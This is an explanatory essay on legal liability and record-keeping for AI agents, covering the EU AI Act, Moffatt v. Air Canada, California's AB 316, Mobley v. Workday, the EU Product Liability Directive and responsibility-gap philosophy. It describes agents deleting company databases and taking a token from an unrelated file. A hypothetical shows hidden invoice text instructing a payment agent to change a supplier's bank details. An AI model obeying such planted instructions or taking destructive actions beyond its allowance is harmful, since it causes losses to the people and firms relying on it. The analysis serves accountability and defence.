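The two approaches could be combined by using an agent's purpose to decide when people need protection from unfair decisions, and its capabilities to decide when it needs a log. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, so a general logging duty for agents with destructive powers would probably require new legislation.

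### Enforcement and evidence of compliance

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). They can already enforce the disclosure duties, but they cannot fine anyone for breaching the high-risk duties on logs or oversight until those apply in December 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly they will interpret a vague term such as "events".

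Most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index did not document a detailed trace of actions for users. Many of them may never count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and a company can keep a log without showing it to users. But an employer using one of these products could find it hard to explain a ranking.

Bengio and colleagues found more progress among large platforms. OpenAI signs the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, and Alibaba Cloud keeps tamper-evident records of changes to agents' credentials. These examples come largely from the companies' own descriptions, which show that the controls are feasible but not that customers use them. Bengio and colleagues also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability. This is a reason to doubt that voluntary guidance will be enough.

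The July amendments gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies.

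The Office generally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, while a company may be allowed to delete the relevant logs after six months. The Office can order a company to preserve data, but if the order comes after those six months, the company may already have deleted the logs.

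## Legal liability when an agent causes harm

People harmed by an agent usually have to bring a civil claim to get compensation, because a fine for missing logs does not compensate them. The company that made or used the agent may respond that the software acted by itself. A Canadian tribunal rejected a version of this defence in 2024, and California has prohibited it since January 2026.

### The defence that the software acted by itself

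In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrote that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages.

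Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal said the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity". The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave out false information, and Moffatt lost money by relying on it.

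The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* has little weight as a precedent. The law scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. It was also an easy case, because the airline ran the chatbot on its own site and spoke to customers through it. It is harder to decide who was careless when one company builds an agent, another supplies its model and a third uses it on someone else's website.

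California's AB 316 bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

The statute leaves other defences in place, and a defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the prohibition as narrow, which seems closer to its likely effect.

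If a car rental firm had sued PocketOS under California law over the deleted bookings, for example, PocketOS could not have used the defence that its coding agent had acted by itself. But it could have blamed the hosting company for carrying out the deletion without a delay, and argued that nobody would expect an agent to take a token from an unrelated file. The rental firm would still have had to prove that PocketOS was careless, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing.

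The foreseeability defence could bring back part of the forbidden argument that the software acted by itself, since "nobody could have predicted this" often means much the same thing. But foreseeability depends on evidence of what the company knew, and each published incident makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance. California's suit against OpenAI also depends on foreseeability.

### When a software company is the employer's agent

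In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of someone else (the principal) and under the principal's control, whereas an AI agent is a program. The two meanings are easy to confuse in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US case about hiring software, where the alleged agent is Workday itself, not its software. The case is therefore compatible with the Ninth Circuit's view of Comet's assistant as a tool.

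Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it only sold software and that the discrimination statutes did not cover it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an order of July 2024 from the federal district court in San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claim to proceed. Her reasoning had three steps:

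1. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. A company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants.
3. Mobley plausibly alleged that employers had delegated this function to Workday, whose tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. It made no difference that software did the work instead of a person reading résumés.

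Judge Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses the program to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of an email provider whose service delivers the rejections.

She also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool would not know this, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. If the vendor were not the employers' agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a good argument for holding vendors directly liable, because suing the employer is not always an adequate substitute.

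At this stage Judge Lin had to accept Mobley's allegations as true, so she did not find that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

Control is the hardest part of the theory, because an employer cannot inspect Workday's models and it is odd to say that someone controls a decision they cannot understand. Chang (2026) answers in *Algorithm as Agent* that the law requires only a right of control, even if the principal rarely uses it. An employer has this right because it can switch off a feature, overrule a result or end the contract. Clients control their lawyers in the same sense, without directing each professional judgement.

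Chang would decide cases by who makes the decision in practice. If recruiters almost always follow a vendor's ranking, the vendor is an agent even though the recruiters formally have the last word. The vendor is not an agent if they treat the ranking as one consideration among several. By this test, OpenAI was not an agent in *Walters v. OpenAI*, because the journalist who had asked ChatGPT a question recognised within about 90 minutes that the answer was false, and so he still decided what to do with it.

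The test is sensible but hard for a vendor to apply in advance, because the same product could make the vendor an agent of one customer but not of another. The agreement among Judge Lin, California's 2025 employment regulations and the plaintiffs' lawyers, which Chang also finds reassuring, is weaker evidence than it looks because the regulations came after Judge Lin's order and the lawyers were arguing for their clients.

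### What the Workday case has and hasn't decided

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday could later argue that their situations differ too much for a joint claim. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be liable under this law even if its customers are not. Applicants from other states may also be able to rely on California law, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from there.

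On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse broader class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), members of the group must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

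Rejected applicants would struggle to supply that evidence, because a rejection email does not normally reveal whether software ranked them. Their lawyers asked Workday for its customers' applicant data, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Maatman and colleagues report that some customers the lawyers approached had suggested asking Workday instead. The judge also let Workday withhold its bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

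The lack of evidence about individual applicants is therefore a poor reason to conclude that the software did not score them. Workday's better argument is that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If that is correct, the outcomes alone cannot show what the feature did. A log of scores for each application would help to settle both points.

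No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantaged any group, whether Workday in fact acted as the employers' agent, or how it would share liability with them. The Workday order interprets discrimination statutes, so it does not make a vendor liable when its AI agent deletes a database or pays the wrong person.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to make it easier to get compensation for some of those other harms. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof that they were careless, and it explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the date as "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026. Older products remain under the 1985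 directive, whose definition of a product does not mention software.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the effect of other products connected to it, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A digital service counts as a component if the product would not work without it, so the hosted language model inside an agent probably counts.

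In a hypothetical case, a woman in Lyon asks a new agent to free up space in her online storage, and it deletes twenty years of family photographs. She has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered a loss and that the defect caused it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the agent's maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is thousands of lines of tool calls.

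The court must presume that the agent was defective if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to provide.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage comes from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It may also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude that defence in some cases.

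Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The woman in Lyon could claim for her photographs, but companies such as SaaStr and PocketOS could not have claimed for their databases. A job applicant could not use the directive to claim for a biased ranking, and someone whose agent only wasted money would have to rely on contract law or another national rule.

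### How missing logs affect a claim

The company in Lyon's case might answer that the woman approved the deletion, and it will produce a log of her approval if it has one. If the company has a log showing that she did not approve and refuses to hand it over, the court must presume a defect.

The result is less clear if the company never kept a log. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company with no record may not have breached it. The woman could argue that proof had become excessively difficult, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. A screenshot of her instruction, like the one Moffatt kept of the chatbot's answer, could then decide the case.

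A company that records little to protect itself would struggle to rebut a presumption, or to prove that the user's own fault contributed to the loss. Records may also be deleted before a claimant sues. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act requires records from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and sets no minimum for most agents. Anyone who plans to claim should therefore immediately ask the company in writing to preserve its records.

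Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that loses electronic records it should have preserved for a lawsuit may have to make up for the loss. A court may assume that the records were unfavourable to that party only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit would normally carry no penalty.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

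US law has long allowed a program to conclude a contract for its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs had agreed. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds the condition that the program's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

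The shopper whose agent bought the wrong water filter had approved that filter as one of two options, so the purchase is clearly attributable to them. They are bound by it even though they never saw the final basket, unless the shop accepts returns or the law gives them another way to cancel.

UETA lets individuals cancel some mistakes they make themselves when dealing with someone else's program. A shopper who types 10 instead of 1 into an automated shop can cancel if the shop gave no chance to correct the number, provided the shopper reports the error promptly and has not benefited from the goods. If the shopper's own agent makes the mistake, the rule does not fit, and the shopper would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. That law is more likely to help if the seller had reason to know something was wrong. A seller should be suspicious of an order for 1,000 household filters, but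 would have no reason to question an order for two.

The outcome is less certain when the agent exceeds its limits. A human agent who lacks permission can still bind a principal if the principal led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had it. Courts could apply the same rule to software. A shop would then have a reasonable case for keeping a sale if it saw only a valid login and a saved card, but not if it had received a signed list of permitted products and sold something else. If the seller itself planted the hidden text that misled the agent, the buyer could cancel the contract for fraud.

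The official comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) assumes that programs will act within preset instructions, but suggests that courts could adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if AI made programs autonomous. AI has since done so, but few decisions yet show how courts will respond when an agent interprets an instruction in a way its user did not intend.

### Whether anyone is responsible

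Liability law can make a company pay for harm even if nobody deserves blame for it. Philosophers disagree about whether machines that learn can cause such harm.

An architecture firm's office manager tells an agent to pay the month's invoices. The firm lets the agent pay known suppliers up to $20,000 without asking. A fraudster has sent an invoice in the name of the firm's surveyor, with a line of white text on a white background. In that line, the fraudster tells any AI system reading it that the surveyor has changed banks and that the manager has already confirmed the new account. The agent replaces the surveyor's bank details and pays $18,000. The money is gone by the time the real surveyor asks about the bill.

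The fraudster is most to blame but has disappeared. Andreas Matthias would doubt that anyone else is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argues that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behaviour. When a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its makers lose that control, and its operator does not gain it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

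Nobody at the architecture firm, the software company or the model vendor knew about the hidden line or chose the payment. If responsibility requires control over this particular action, Matthias is right that there is a gap. But people are often responsible for harm from risks they knew about only in general. A restaurant that leaves meat unrefrigerated is responsible when a guest falls ill, even if it could not have predicted which one. Vendors warn that agents may follow instructions hidden in documents, so the software company could foresee this kind of fraud without knowing about this invoice. Matthias's argument is more convincing for failures that nobody had thought of, such as some of the coordination between OpenAI's agents.

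In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and can be responsible for that harm because of being in command. By analogy, a firm is responsible for harm its payment agent causes because the firm put the agent in charge of payments and could have withheld that power. The firm therefore cannot simply blame the software. The comparison is less fair to a small business, though, because it has no means of examining the product it gives orders to.

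Daniel Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new technology. The firm can ask the software company to explain why a supplier's document could change bank details, demand a repair, and criticise the company if it refuses. These responses are worthwhile even before anyone has established who was at fault, but they don't settle whether the company deserves blame for the lost $18,000, which was Matthias's question.

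Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) is concerned that people will blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, she compares the system's human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot switched itself off. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors more than on the automation, which had left them with little practice for such an emergency.

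The manager is in a similar position. If the agent had asked "Pay surveyor $18,000?" and the manager had clicked yes, the log would show human approval, but the prompt would not have mentioned the new account. The manager could easily be blamed for the loss anyway. Elish's warning doesn't mean that the nearest person is always innocent. A manager who dismissed a clear warning that the bank details had changed and nobody had checked them with the surveyor would deserve some of the blame.

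### Dividing the loss from the fraudulent invoice

The firm bears the loss first. Its bank will probably treat the payment as authorised because it was made with the firm's valid login, and the firm still has to pay the surveyor for the work. A fair division of the loss would depend on what each party could have done to prevent the fraud. The shares below are a judgement on these facts, not a prediction of what a court would award.

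| Party | What it controlled | Fair share | What would change the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager (user) | The instruction to pay the invoices | Nothing | Ignoring a clear warning about the new account |
| Architecture firm (employer) | The $20,000 limit and the rules for checking suppliers | About $6,000 | Switching off a check that the product offered |
| Software company | Which information could change bank details, and when the agent had to ask | About $12,000 | Having provided a reliable check that the firm disabled |
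| Model vendor | How well the model resisted hidden instructions | Nothing | Promising reliable resistance, or concealing a known weakness |

The software company bears the largest share of the loss because it could have stopped the fraud with ordinary code. A rule that no document may change a supplier's bank details without confirmation through a separate channel would have worked however the model read the invoice. The firm bears some of the loss because it let the software pay large amounts without a second check, even though fraud with changed bank details is older than AI agents.

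Sparing the model vendor is the most debatable part, because its model followed the fraudster's instruction and a vendor that never pays for such failures has less reason to prevent them. But if the vendor had clearly warned that its model could not reliably resist hidden text, the software company knew it had to add its own safeguard. For the injuries it covers, the EU directive instead lets the injured person claim the full damage from either company if both are liable for it, and the companies settle the shares between themselves. The fraudster's part in the harm does not reduce what the companies owe that person.

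The directive would not help the architecture firm, because the firm is a company and has lost only money. In the United States, AB 316 would prevent the software company from blaming the agent's autonomy, but not from pointing to the firm's high payment limit. The software company could probably also rely on its contract. Business software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, for example at a year's fees, and US negligence law often leaves purely financial losses between businesses to their contract. The firm has no contract with the model vendor.

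If the contract caps the software company's liability at one year's fees, or $2,400, the firm would bear at least $15,600 of the loss, compared with the $6,000 that seems fair. To recover even that $2,400, the firm would need the original invoice file with its hidden line, the text the model received, the tool call that changed the account and a record of any confirmation. The software company may hold all of these except the invoice. A small firm can rarely negotiate a higher cap, but it can lower the payment limit and phone a supplier before accepting a new account number.
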